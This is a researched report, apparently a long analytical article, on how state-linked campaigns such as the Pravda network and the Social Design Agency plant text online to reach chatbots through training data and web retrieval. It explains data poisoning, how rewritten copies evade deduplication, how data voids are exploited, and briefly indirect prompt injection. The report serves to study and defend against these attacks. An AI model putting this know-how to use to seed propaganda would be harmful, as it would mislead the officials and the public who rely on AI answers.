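# Planting text on the web to shift the AI advice that governments receive

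## How does a web page reach the advice a government gets from a chatbot?

A large language model, or model, is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer text. A chatbot is a product that runs on one. Much of what models learn comes from the public web, and many chatbots also search the web while they answer, so anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence them. Seeding means publishing text so that models will learn it in training or find it when answering. States have an obvious interest in seeding, and the most common example is the Pravda network, a group of several hundred websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Officials who write advice for ministers use chatbots too, and many of those chatbots run on the same few models. This raises the concern that one campaign could bias the analysis that many cabinets receive, though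 the size of that effect is still an open question.

Public debate about planted text tends to conflate three findings: that somebody tried to influence models, that planted text is in the models' data, and that the models' answers have measurably changed. Evidence for one does not establish the next, because a planted page can fail at many points between being published and affecting the advice a minister receives. Following one page through the process is the easiest way to see where.

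In an invented case, an electrical fault burns down a guard post one Monday at Kessen, a river crossing between two small countries, Norvia and Sudria. Nobody dies. That night, a website that looks like a local newspaper publishes a 600-word article falsely claiming that Norvian soldiers crossed the river, set fire to the post and killed three Sudrian guards. The article can become part of the text used to train a future model (the training route), or a chatbot can find it in a web search and summarise it (the retrieval route).

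### The training route

First, a crawler has to save the article to a collection of web text. A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Some AI companies run their own, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Many developers also use Common Crawl, a free public archive that a nonprofit of the same name has been building since 2008. Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages, and by its own figures 64% of large language models have trained on its data. The archive still covers only a small part of the web, a share that its main crawl engineer called "very, very small" in an interview for the Mozilla Foundation (2024).

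Collection can fail for technical reasons. Common Crawl's program saves a page's raw code but does not run its scripts, so if a site uses scripts to load its articles, the archive holds the pages without the article text. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of the archive that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published in April 2026, found such pages in place of articles from one group of pro-China sites. For this example, we assume that the Kessen article is in plain text and is collected.

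Developers then filter out most of what the crawlers collected. Commercial developers seldom describe this step in detail, but *Olmo 3* (2025) does so for the Allen Institute for AI's open model, and its figures give a rough idea of how likely a page is to pass the filters.

| Step | What it removes | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages up to the end of 2024 | | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | Spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, heavy repetition, text not in English | 38.8 billion |
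| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies that differ only slightly, for instance in a header | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated-passage removal | Boilerplate that recurs across pages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality | Pages with low quality scores or on topics the developers wanted less of | 3.15 billion |

These filters assess the form of a text, and no step checks whether its claims are true, such as whether Norvian soldiers crossed a river. The quality score comes from a small classifier trained to score text that resembles explanations and chatbot conversations above ordinary crawled pages. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on the same kind of processing, describes existing Common Crawl pipelines as similar, with most relying on general rules about repetition, language and rough quality. Some developers do screen for content. The pipeline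 in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) includes a model that detects material the developer's policy prohibits, but a sober-looking news report about a border clash would probably pass unless the policy covered its source.

Deduplication is the bigger obstacle for a propagandist. If two hundred sites carry the Kessen article word for word, the software keeps one copy. In *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset that draws on twelve years of Common Crawl, removing exact copies reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Rewriting the article for each site gets round this, because software that compares wording will treat each version as a separate document. About a third of the web documents that survived deduplication in *Olmo 3* went into the final mix, so a distinct, fluent article in English has a fair chance of being included, depending on its topic and its score.

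The article then becomes part of the data for pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The model works through trillions of words, predicting each next fragment of text (a token) from the ones before it. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right prediction more likely. The Kessen article would make up about 800 of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 mix, or about one part in seven billion. Training on it may leave the model with a slightly stronger association between Norvian soldiers and attacks on the border or, if the same text recurs often enough, an ability to reproduce passages of it, but the model keeps no copy that anyone could look up. Placing text in a model's training data to change its behaviour is called data poisoning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology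 notes in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025) that the common practice of scraping training data from many public sources makes models more vulnerable to data poisoning.

Post-training, the later training that shapes how the model answers, can mask the effect of planted text. In the sequence that NIST sets out, developers train the model on examples of ideal replies, collect human judgements of which replies are better, and then reward the model for replies that people would prefer. A chatbot trained this way might answer a question about Kessen with a caveat, give both governments' accounts, or decline to assign blame, but the association from pretraining can persist. For this reason, DFRLab ran its tests on a model without post-training. A chatbot may therefore reply carefully even though its training data included planted text, and it may not repeat propaganda that the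 model recited before post-training.

### The retrieval route

Retrieval means fetching documents, often by web search, and giving them to the model while it answers. The model does not change. Suppose a search crawler adds the Kessen article to an index, and an official then asks a chatbot what happened at Kessen. The chatbot turns the question into a search query, and the search returns a handful of pages. The software gives the model the text of those pages along with the question, and the model writes a summary. This can happen within hours or days of the article's publication.

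The outcome depends largely on what else the search returns. On a well-covered subject, the article would compete with news agencies and official statements. Kessen is a data void, a subject on which few or no reliable pages exist, so a search returns whatever somebody has published. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018, and *Data Voids*, by Golebiewski and boyd, describes how manipulators exploit such gaps in search engines. They observe that most voids can be harmless until an event such as breaking news sends many people to search for the same term. A fire at a border post unknown abroad is such an event.

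A page can also carry hidden commands to the model, which NIST classes as a separate attack called indirect prompt injection. The Kessen article doesn't need hidden commands, because even a faithful summary of it is harmful.

Something close to this happened in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, a feature that writes answers from search results, stated as fact that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of r/poisonAI, a Reddit forum that tries to feed false material to AI systems, had spread the story. The answer cited a false article from an outlet named WKNA49 next to an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* dates the outlet's story to 7 June, and the database dates the incident to 25 June. Tom's Guide took WKNA49 for an official news channel, while Ferdinand,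 in *When the Internet Lies to AI*, described a fake local news website. A busy official may be no better at judging such a source than people who write about these hoaxes.

Ferdinand, a security specialist, saw no evidence that the model's weights had changed; the search had supplied false pages and the model had summarised them. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, nonetheless points to poisoned training data. That confuses poisoned training data with false search results, which need different remedies. One successful prank also doesn't show how often such attempts work. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, reported that the chatbots did surprisingly well.

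### How the two routes compare

Text published on the web takes months to reach a model through training. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page says the model's training data ends in June 2026 and gives a release date of 1 September 2026, a gap of two to three months. For JoyAI-LLM Flash, about six months passed between the last web data and the paper, and for Olmo 3, nearly a year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 and, as a separate tool, web search. If the Kessen fire happened this autumn, none of these models could have learned of it in training, and the false article could only enter an answer through a search. Training is therefore a poor way to influence advice during a crisis. It is better suited to influencing background information, such as which army has a record of raids or whose claim to the river is older, but a campaign would have to plant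 that text well before anyone needed the information.

Planted text takes longer to reach a chatbot's answers through training than through retrieval, but its effect lasts longer. Anthropic does not plan to retire Claude Fable 5.1 before September 2027, so text that it learned from in training can affect its answers for at least twelve months after its release. The web archives used for training last longer than any model. Olmo 3 drew on 104 Common Crawl releases, some of them many years old, and a planted article can turn up in a future model's training data even after its publisher has deleted it. In retrieval, by contrast, the article matters only while it is online and ranks well, and better reporting on Kessen may push it down the rankings within days.

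A retrieved claim usually comes with a link that the official can open, while a claim the model absorbed in training has no citation. The link may reassure the official more than it should, as with the ABC report that had nothing to do with rabies. Ferdinand also points out that ten pages repeating one lie are not ten independent sources. A single answer can mix both kinds of claim, placing linked facts from a search within an account of the border's history that the model learned in training.

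A company that runs a chatbot can block a website from its search results as soon as somebody notices the planted text. Site owners can also restrict crawlers, and OpenAI says its search systems take about 24 hours to adjust when a site changes its crawling instructions. But the owner of the Kessen site wants it to be crawled, so the chatbot company has to block it, and the owner can then move to a new address. Blocking a site also comes too late for text already collected for training. A site owner who blocks ClaudeBot, for example, signals only that Anthropic should exclude the site's future material from training.

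DFRLab goes further and writes that a full retrain is the only fix for a trained model. That looks too strong, because NIST lists two kinds of "machine unlearning". Approximate methods adjust the weights to remove the influence of chosen records. Exact methods retrain the model from scratch or from a saved checkpoint, which takes more computing but gives firmer guarantees. NIST discusses both as ways of removing a user's data on request, when the developer knows what to remove. A developer who wanted to remove the Kessen article would first have to find out that it was in the training data.

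### From the answer to the minister

The official who asked about Kessen works in the foreign ministry of a third country, which is deciding whether to renew a licence for arms exports to Norvia. The chatbot's answer has three paragraphs and four links. The official copies two sentences into a draft memo without phoning the embassy in Sudria, which would have stopped the claim from going further. A head of unit then cuts the memo to one page and removes the links. All that remains in the minister's briefing is one line saying that Norvian forces killed three border guards on Monday, and nobody reading it can tell that it came from a chatbot or which web page the chatbot used.

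In this version the planted page has produced a false fact, a statement that the record contradicts. It could instead have produced a slanted framing, which is less obvious and may not contain any false statements. For example, the chatbot might get the fire right but call Norvia "the aggressor in earlier clashes", set out Sudria's complaints at length and give Norvia's reply half a sentence. A third possible effect is a changed recommendation, where the memo advises the minister to refuse the licence when it would otherwise have advised renewal.

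These effects need not occur together. If the ministry had already decided to refuse the licence on other grounds, the false claim about three dead guards would make the memo wrong without changing the advice. If the decision was close, a memo with no errors could change it through emphasis alone. The effects also need different tests. An official can check a false fact against one reliable report. Slant shows up only across many answers, because any one choice of emphasis may be defensible. To detect a changed recommendation, someone has to ask the model the same question with and without the planted text and compare the advice. An audit, which scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, may count only the falsehoods the model repeats, and that count doesn't measure the effect on policy.

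Officials in other capitals may be asking about Kessen on the same morning, and some will be using a shared model, meaning one underlying model that several governments consult, whether or not through the same product. NIST describes this arrangement as common, with a small number of large models supporting many applications, so that a weakness in one model can affect a wide range of users. If the article changed the model's weights, every government that relies on that model has the changed version. Search results vary more because they depend on the language and wording of the question and on the search engine behind the product, so two ministries using the same model may receive different pages. But while Kessen remains a data void, both may well receive the same page.

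## What have state-linked networks done to reach chatbots?

Most of the documented attempts to plant text where chatbots will find it are Russian, and the largest is the Pravda network. Investigators know it mainly from studying its websites, so they have had to infer its operators' intent. There is better evidence of intent for the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm whose leaked plans name AI platforms as a target. Russian operators have also invented several research institutes, and Chinese firms have republished state media under new names, but in most of those cases there is no evidence that they were targeting chatbots.

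### The Pravda network

France's agency against foreign digital interference, VIGINUM, exposed the network in *Portal Kombat* (2024). Starting from one site aimed at French readers, the agency used shared server addresses, page code and a browser icon to identify a network of 193 sites. The oldest group, 147 sites dating back as far as 2013, carried mainly local news for places in Russia and Ukraine. Another 41 went up between April and December 2022, after the full-scale invasion, for Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns. The last five date from June 2023 and were aimed at Western countries that supported Ukraine.

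Software copied all of the sites' articles from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and local institutions, translated them where needed and published them. The five newest sites put out 152,464 articles in under three months. Nobody seems to have read them first. One French article translated the surname of Catherine Colonna, then foreign minister, as "The Column", and some videos for French and German viewers kept their Russian titles. VIGINUM assumed the sites were meant for human readers. It said the operators wanted to present the invasion favourably and denigrate Ukraine's leaders, and that they tried to raise the sites' search rankings to reach more people.

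The translation errors suggested Russian-speaking operators. A follow-up by VIGINUM (2024) treated it as proven that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, had helped to create and run the network. *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), by DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, traced the sites to the same company. TigerWeb's owner had previously worked for a firm behind the websites of Crimea's Russian-backed government, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*. That links the network to the state, but it doesn't show who pays for the sites or who instructs TigerWeb. VIGINUM also suspected a tie to Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that made fake copies of Western news sites, because 304 of that campaign's automated accounts had shared Pravda articles. This evidence is weak, because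 the accounts had shared only six links between them.

The network has grown, though the counts are hard to compare. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, listed 41 sites in *Pravda en.com* (2024), apparently leaving out most of the older local portals that VIGINUM had included. A year later it counted 150, as Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and by April 2026 it had counted 370, with 286 still active. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), from the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, found 182 web addresses leading to only 97 distinct sites. The newer sites covered much of Africa and Asia, as well as single subjects such as NATO or Emmanuel Macron. A site for Syria appeared soon after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

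### Are the sites written for machines?

The American Sunlight Project argued that they probably are, and called the technique LLM grooming. Its argument rests mainly on the fact that the sites publish so much but have few readers. Its researchers counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in two days and scaled the count up to 97 sites, which gave an estimate of more than 3.6 million articles a year. The estimate is rough, because one Serbian-language site published half of the articles counted, but it is probably low. The site aimed at the United States, which was not in the sample, published 3,474 articles in two days, more than all ten sampled sites together. CheckFirst and DFRLab later built a dashboard to track the network's output, and *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* gives a total of more than 3.7 million articles.

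The sites had few readers. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting an average of 29 seconds. Of the 67 Telegram channels that the sites promoted, half had eight followers or fewer. The sites had no search box, and their front pages sometimes would not scroll. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the most likely audience was search crawlers and the programs that collect training data. It also offered two other explanations, and all three could be true at once. The operators might want to saturate the web with their material, or they might want people to see the same story in several places and so come to believe it.

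Low readership is weaker evidence of an intent to reach chatbots than it seems. Once the copying software exists, another site costs very little to run, so operators can keep it going without readers, especially if someone pays them per site or article. The poor design may be carelessness, which is common across the network. The early Western sites also had some visitors, averaging about 31,000 visits each in November 2023.

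The American Sunlight Project also pointed to timing, dating the Pravda sites to February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But VIGINUM had found the same copying method on the sites for Ukrainian towns, the first of which went up in April 2022, before ChatGPT was available.

Search rankings suggest another aim, which was to exploit data voids by ranking for rare phrases in the news. When VIGINUM tested Google in October 2023, the French site did not come up near the top for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but it came first for "leader palestine syndicate". This tactic works on a person using Google as well as on a chatbot that searches the web, so the operators could have reached chatbots without having them in mind.

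Copying the same article across many sites is also a poor way to get it into training data, because developers remove duplicates, though the American Sunlight Project acknowledged that it didn't know how thoroughly. Translating or rewriting the article avoids some of this filtering.

By April 2026, DFRLab called it almost certain that the network's operators want to shape models' answers. It pointed to the sites' instructions to crawlers and to their sitemaps, files that list a site's pages so that crawlers can find them quickly. Both help Common Crawl, but sites built to appear in Google usually have them too. The published evidence fits an attempt to reach search engines about as well, so it doesn't justify "almost certain".

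Marketing firms do similar work for ordinary clients. Generative engine optimisation aims to get a company or product into chatbots' answers, much as search engine optimisation aims to get its pages to the top of search results. Practitioners make pages easy for crawlers to read and try to get the client's name onto other sites. The American Sunlight Project noted that this industry was growing, and distinguished grooming from marketing by the propagandist's malign intent. A propagandist could hire such a firm or copy its methods, and the resulting website would look like any other well-marketed one. Investigators therefore need the operators' own statements to establish intent.

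John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist who lives in Moscow, openly told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could change AI around the world (Basic Thinking, 2025). The Decoder also quotes him as saying that more diverse material has more influence on training and on future AI.

*Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, by the research group gnidaproject, says that until late 2024 Dougan was responsible for fake news sites for Storm-1516, a Russian operation that spreads fabricated stories. It also cites a US Treasury statement that a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, gave money and guidance for an AI server and a network of 100 websites. The group considers Dougan almost certainly one of the people involved. The speech therefore shows that somebody close to Russian state operations had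 the idea and was putting it to officials. It doesn't show that TigerWeb had the same idea, and gnidaproject describes no role for Dougan in the Pravda network.

### Pravda links on Wikipedia

Pravda articles can also reach models through better-known websites. VIGINUM noticed an early case in December 2023, when a user cited two Pravda articles on a French Wikipedia page about a naval operation in the Red Sea, one day after the page appeared. CheckFirst then searched Wikipedia systematically, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Russian-language pages had 922 of the links, Ukrainian pages 580 and English pages 133.

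Developers value Wikipedia as training data, and it made up about 3% of the data for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. But a footnote that links to a Pravda article does not put that article into the training text. The link matters if an editor has copied a false claim from the article into the Wikipedia page, or if a chatbot or crawler follows the link.

The links are also weak evidence of a campaign to edit Wikipedia. DFRLab took overlaps between biographies in different languages as a sign of coordination, but volunteers who translate a page often keep its sources. The links most often led to crimea-news.com, one of the old local portals, which an editor looking for local news could have used in good faith.

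Elsewhere, people often link to the network to criticise it. On X, 153 Community Notes (user-written corrections) cited it, most of them to debunk a claim or point out the Russian connection. ISD, a think tank that studies online manipulation, found hundreds of outside webpages that link to the network, including pages on the sites of news organisations, fact-checkers and universities. ISD distinguished pages that treat Pravda articles as credible from pages that refute them.

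### The Social Design Agency's plans

The Social Design Agency's documents record what operators planned, so they are better evidence of intent than a website's design. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have sanctioned the firm, and in 2024 an FBI agent testified that Russia's presidential administration directed and controlled it. In May 2026 the news site Delfi Estonia and its partners published findings from a new leak. Bloomberg reporters Baker and Bengani (2026) examined 73 files dating from May 2023 to April 2026 for *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*.

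The leak looks genuine. Its screenshots show 42 websites in the operation's publishing system, and Bloomberg confirmed from historical internet records that all 42 had existed and that almost all had shared one Russian address. Thomas Rid, a disinformation specialist at Johns Hopkins University, also assumed it was real, according to osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) note in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* that many files have no clear author and might come from the agency, the presidential administration or somewhere else. But the leaked chats show an official of the presidential administration handling money and approvals.

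One planning file, available in translation as *Projects 2026*, lists eight projects. Two are "self-populating knowledge bases", in effect imitation encyclopedias, for Germany and Armenia. The plans for both explicitly target AI models. The monthly goals for each are to edit 100 articles, make 100 images for them, promote the edited articles in search engines 200 times and "train" six AI platforms on them 500 times.

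The file puts the word "training" in quotation marks and does not explain what it means. The agency cannot itself train OpenAI's or Google's models. It could publish the articles and wait for crawlers to collect them, or its staff could paste them into chatbots 500 times a month. Pasting them would affect other users only if the companies later trained on those conversations. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that the agency floods the web with pages that cite one another, and that this would be its indirect way of reaching chatbots.

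Press reports disagree about whether 200,000 pages for the German encyclopedia already existed. Osna.fm, summarising the German news site T-Online, describes them as planned. Baker and Bengani write that the pages "were created", citing a planning document dated 15 January. The translated file also states that the database already held more than 200,000 pages, while staff were still assembling the content. This is the agency's own claim, and it doesn't show that the pages were published. The file mentions servers and empty site frames, and the planning document that Bloomberg saw gives no website names.

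Most of the 200,000 pages were probably copies of ordinary Wikipedia articles, as the Armenian ones were. At 100 edits a month, the agency would alter 1,200 pages a year, or 0.6% of the total. The untouched pages would make the site look like a real encyclopedia, and a reader who checked a few pages would probably find nothing wrong. But developers' software would discard many of the copies as duplicates, and might discard some of the lightly edited pages with them.

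A proposal dated 14 April, less than two months before Armenia's parliamentary election, described a clone of Wikipedia that would include a page accusing a leading politician of invented crimes. Editors would track which pages drew the most readers and add their own material to them. The proposal called for hosting the site in Turkey to hide the Russian connection, and forecast 5,000 visitors a day within three months.

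Baker and Bengani found three sites, all registered in January, that hosted Russian-language Wikipedia pages about Armenia. One site used a hosting company with an office in Turkey. A media group that works with the agency runs websites that credited images to the same site. These clues make the agency's involvement likely but don't prove it. The provider suspended all three sites on 9 June, two days after the election. The prime minister, whom Russian operators had been attacking, won decisively.

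Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubted that such copies could last without many editors to keep them current. He may be right about their readership, but whether a site lasts matters less for training, since archived copies remain after it is gone. Russia also has Ruwiki, an openly Russian encyclopedia that began in 2023 as a copy of Wikipedia and calls the 2022 massacre at Bucha a "provocation".

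Most of the figures in the leak come from a contractor describing its own work, and contractors have reason to exaggerate when they want the next budget. In an earlier leak, which VSquare reported, the agency claimed to have produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. That is about 280,000 a day from a staff that included eight "commentators" and one "bot farm operator". The newer files include an estimate of 86 million views for a false story that Ukraine's president had bought his mother an apartment in Dubai. Nobody could verify that number independently, according to RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*, and the "project contractors" who shared the story accounted for only about 10 million of the views.

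The line about AI platforms may likewise be meant to impress a client. It sets a monthly quota, much as earlier plans did for cartoons and memes, and the file contains no measure of whether any chatbot's answers changed. Laine and colleagues quote a claim from a leaked message that the more influence campaigns Russia takes part in, the stronger its image as a global power. If that is the aim, news coverage of a plot to corrupt AI is useful even if the plot doesn't affect any model.

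Baker and Bengani reported the campaign's plans, websites and quotas, but no change in any chatbot's answers. Some accounts nevertheless treat the plan as if it had already worked, including an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites*, which describes the campaign as directly influencing AI systems' answers.

### Invented institutes

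Russian operators have also set up organisations that look independent, because journalists and officials are more willing to quote a claim that appears to come from a research centre. A chatbot that searches the web may also treat these organisations' websites as respectable sources.

The Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group, is an early example. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late mercenary leader who also ran a Russian troll farm, helped establish it in March 2021, according to DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin actors push multilingual biolab hoax targeting Armenia* (2025). DFRLab links it to Storm-1516 because the same influencers and platforms often spread both groups' material. The Foundation is older than ChatGPT, and DFRLab describes its work as spreading propaganda and recruiting sympathetic voices, so any effect on chatbots probably began as a by-product. The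 British think tank Demos has since tested whether chatbots repeat the Foundation's claims.

The Social Design Agency's plans for 2026 include a think tank with sites in four languages, each of which would publish 50 reworked summaries a month of other institutes' reports. The World Center for Strategic Studies, an English site that fits this description, dates from March 2026. One of its lead articles summarised a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and concluded that Europe faced an economic and political crisis, a conclusion absent from the original. A summary like this is harder to catch than an invented event because the paper it cites is real.

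Another leaked proposal was for an institute in Haifa with three Israeli founders, which would cost about 8.8 million roubles ($125,000) for the first six months. The institute was meant to supply a "reputable source" for Israeli and foreign media to quote, so its intended audience was journalists. Blau (2026), in *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe*, found no indication that anyone had set it up.

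In August 2026 OpenAI exposed the International Burke Institute, which had a website and claimed to be an expert community based in Israel. The institute ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI traced its promotion to ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. Their users wrote prompts in Russian and asked the chatbot to hide signs of their native language. OpenAI also checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Some were under the wrong author's name, including an article on migration attributed to a professor of food science.

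The evidence ties the institute's promoters to Russia more firmly than it ties the institute itself. A handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the accounts. The institute rejects the allegations, according to The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI does not describe chatbots as the institute's target, and most of the institute's social media posts drew few views. But Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that Meta found the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. A chatbot's search or a quality filter could rate a paper on such a site as credible, whatever its intended audience.

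The operation's Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each and did better than its posts elsewhere. OpenAI still judged the immediate impact limited. It thought the institute mattered more than the audience reached so far, because operators could later build on a body that looked credible.

### China

In 2024 Google's threat intelligence team attributed a network it called Glassbridge to a group of connected Chinese public relations firms. The firms distribute Chinese state media through websites that present it under other names. Many of those sites use scripts to load their articles, which is why DFRLab found empty pages in Common Crawl. Someone trying to influence training data would be unlikely to build sites that way, so Glassbridge is poor evidence of an attempt to reach models.

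The paid press releases on the same sites were readable, however. One of them promoted a documentary on the Iraq War by China Global Television Network, a state broadcaster, and DFRLab found signs that a Meta model had learned it in training. The broadcaster had timed the documentary for an American summit on democracy in March 2023, which suggests it wanted public attention that week. State media content can get into a model's training data through ordinary publicity like this, even if nobody planned to put it there.

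OpenAI has also described operations of Chinese origin that used ChatGPT to write social media comments, some attacking US tariffs. The operators were trying to reach social media users rather than to influence chatbots. Accounts connected with the tariff comments also falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, which could hurt OpenAI's reputation but does not affect its models' answers.

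## How much state-written text is in training data, and does it tilt the models?

State media make up well under 1% of the English web pages in training data, but a much larger share in some smaller languages. Up to a quarter of Chinese-language pages on certain political subjects contain text that the Chinese state wrote or selected. Most state-written text is ordinary publishing for human readers. Models also describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English, and state control of the media is probably part of the reason. Nobody has yet shown that material from the Pravda network has changed a trained model.

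### Russian text in Common Crawl

In the same audit that found empty Glassbridge pages, DFRLab counted the pages in Common Crawl from the Pravda network's English-language site. The archive held 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A single crawl contains about two billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages came from one crawl, they would make up one item in 50,000. The count seems to cover the whole archive, so the true share is lower, at about one in 600,000 if the pages are spread over a year of monthly crawls.

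Filtering would reduce the number further. If Pravda pages survived at the average rate for crawled pages in *Olmo 3*, about 500 of the 40,000 would reach the final mix. If they all passed the rule-based filters, as fluent English news might, and then survived the later steps at the average rate, about 3,200 would.

DFRLab nevertheless thought it almost certain that this material would skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The count alone can't support that, because the effect on a given subject also depends on how many other pages discuss it, which DFRLab did not measure. There is a great deal of independent reporting in English on the main events of the war in Ukraine, but a few dozen Pravda pages could be most of the training text on a data void like the invented fire at Kessen.

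DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without post-training, had learned Russian text. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it. When the researchers entered the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, the model completed the article almost word for word. The article promoted a false story about American biolabs in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had saved it at least 17 times in 2023.

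The same test failed with Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Doppelgänger campaign, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab correctly concluded that text in the archive doesn't necessarily reach a model. But the failed test doesn't show that Meta left this site out of its training data, because models can recite only a small part of what they were trained on, mostly passages that recur often.

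A model that can recite an article also won't necessarily repeat its claims in an answer. DFRLab did not ask the model whether the United States had run biolabs in Ukraine, and it might have answered correctly even though it could complete RT's article.

The audit could not test Pravda text because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles appeared later. DFRLab chose the model because few base models of that size are public. The audit's results show that Pravda pages are in a common source of training data and that one model had memorised one RT article, but not that any model has learned Pravda material or that any model's answers have changed.

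### State media in filtered training data

Common Crawl is unfiltered, so the text left after filtering is a better measure of what models learn from. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) used two already filtered public training datasets, FineWeb for English and FineWeb-2 for other languages. They extracted every page from the websites of known state media outlets. The resulting collection, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

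The collection includes independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and state-controlled media, whose editorial line is set by a government. To separate them, Li and colleagues used ratings from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control.

State media, both controlled and independent, accounted for 0.36% of English pages in 2013, about 0.6% in early 2017 and 0.19% in 2025. Controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39% to 93%. It jumped in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, and again in 2024, when the number from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its earlier level. Li and colleagues attribute that fall to publishers blocking crawlers.

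The 93% mostly reflects the decline of independent state broadcasters rather than growth in controlled outlets. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives controlled outlets about 0.14% of all English pages in 2013, 0.4% in early 2017 and 0.18% in 2025. Independent state broadcasters, meanwhile, fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. A model trained on the latest crawl would get about the same share of its text from controlled state media as one trained on the 2013 crawl, but far less from broadcasters like the BBC to balance it. Private newspapers also provide balance, so state media's share of news pages would be more informative than its share of the whole web, but Li and colleagues did not calculate it.

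The labels also affect the trend. Li and colleagues applied State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings to every year. That year, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which includes Voice of America, from independent to controlled. The United States has more English pages in the collection than any other country, with 15.7 million against Russia's 8.3 million and China's 2.4 million. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%. The controlled group also includes Al Jazeera, so its outlets have very different reputations.

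Many of the pages are repeats. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on more thoroughly deduplicated data did worse. As a result, the 79 million English articles in WorldStateMedia come from 21 million distinct web addresses, so the average article appears almost four times. Deduplication therefore does less to limit copies of an article that stays online for years than copies of one that appears on many sites in the same month.

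State media have a much larger share in some other languages, as the figures from Li and colleagues show.

| Language | Pages in the dataset | From state media | Part of the state media labelled controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
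| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A high share of state media pages need not mean propaganda. In Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, all of these pages come from independent broadcasters, and the share is high because small languages have few other publishers. The Uyghur figure is about 30,000 pages, fewer than the English Pravda pages in Common Crawl. That would be a negligible share of an English crawl, but it is more than a sixth of the Uyghur pages in the dataset. A state that wanted to influence models through training would need far less text to dominate a small language than to have a noticeable effect in English.

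Li and colleagues tested what happens when a model retrieves this material, and found that its answers about disputed territories moved towards the claims of the country whose media it was given. They did not train a model on the material. The main source of evidence on training is a set of studies about China.

### Chinese state text on ordinary websites

Li and colleagues' figure of 0.2% of Chinese-language pages covers only state media outlets' own websites, and Chinese state text often appears elsewhere. In *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six linked studies published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for the text itself.

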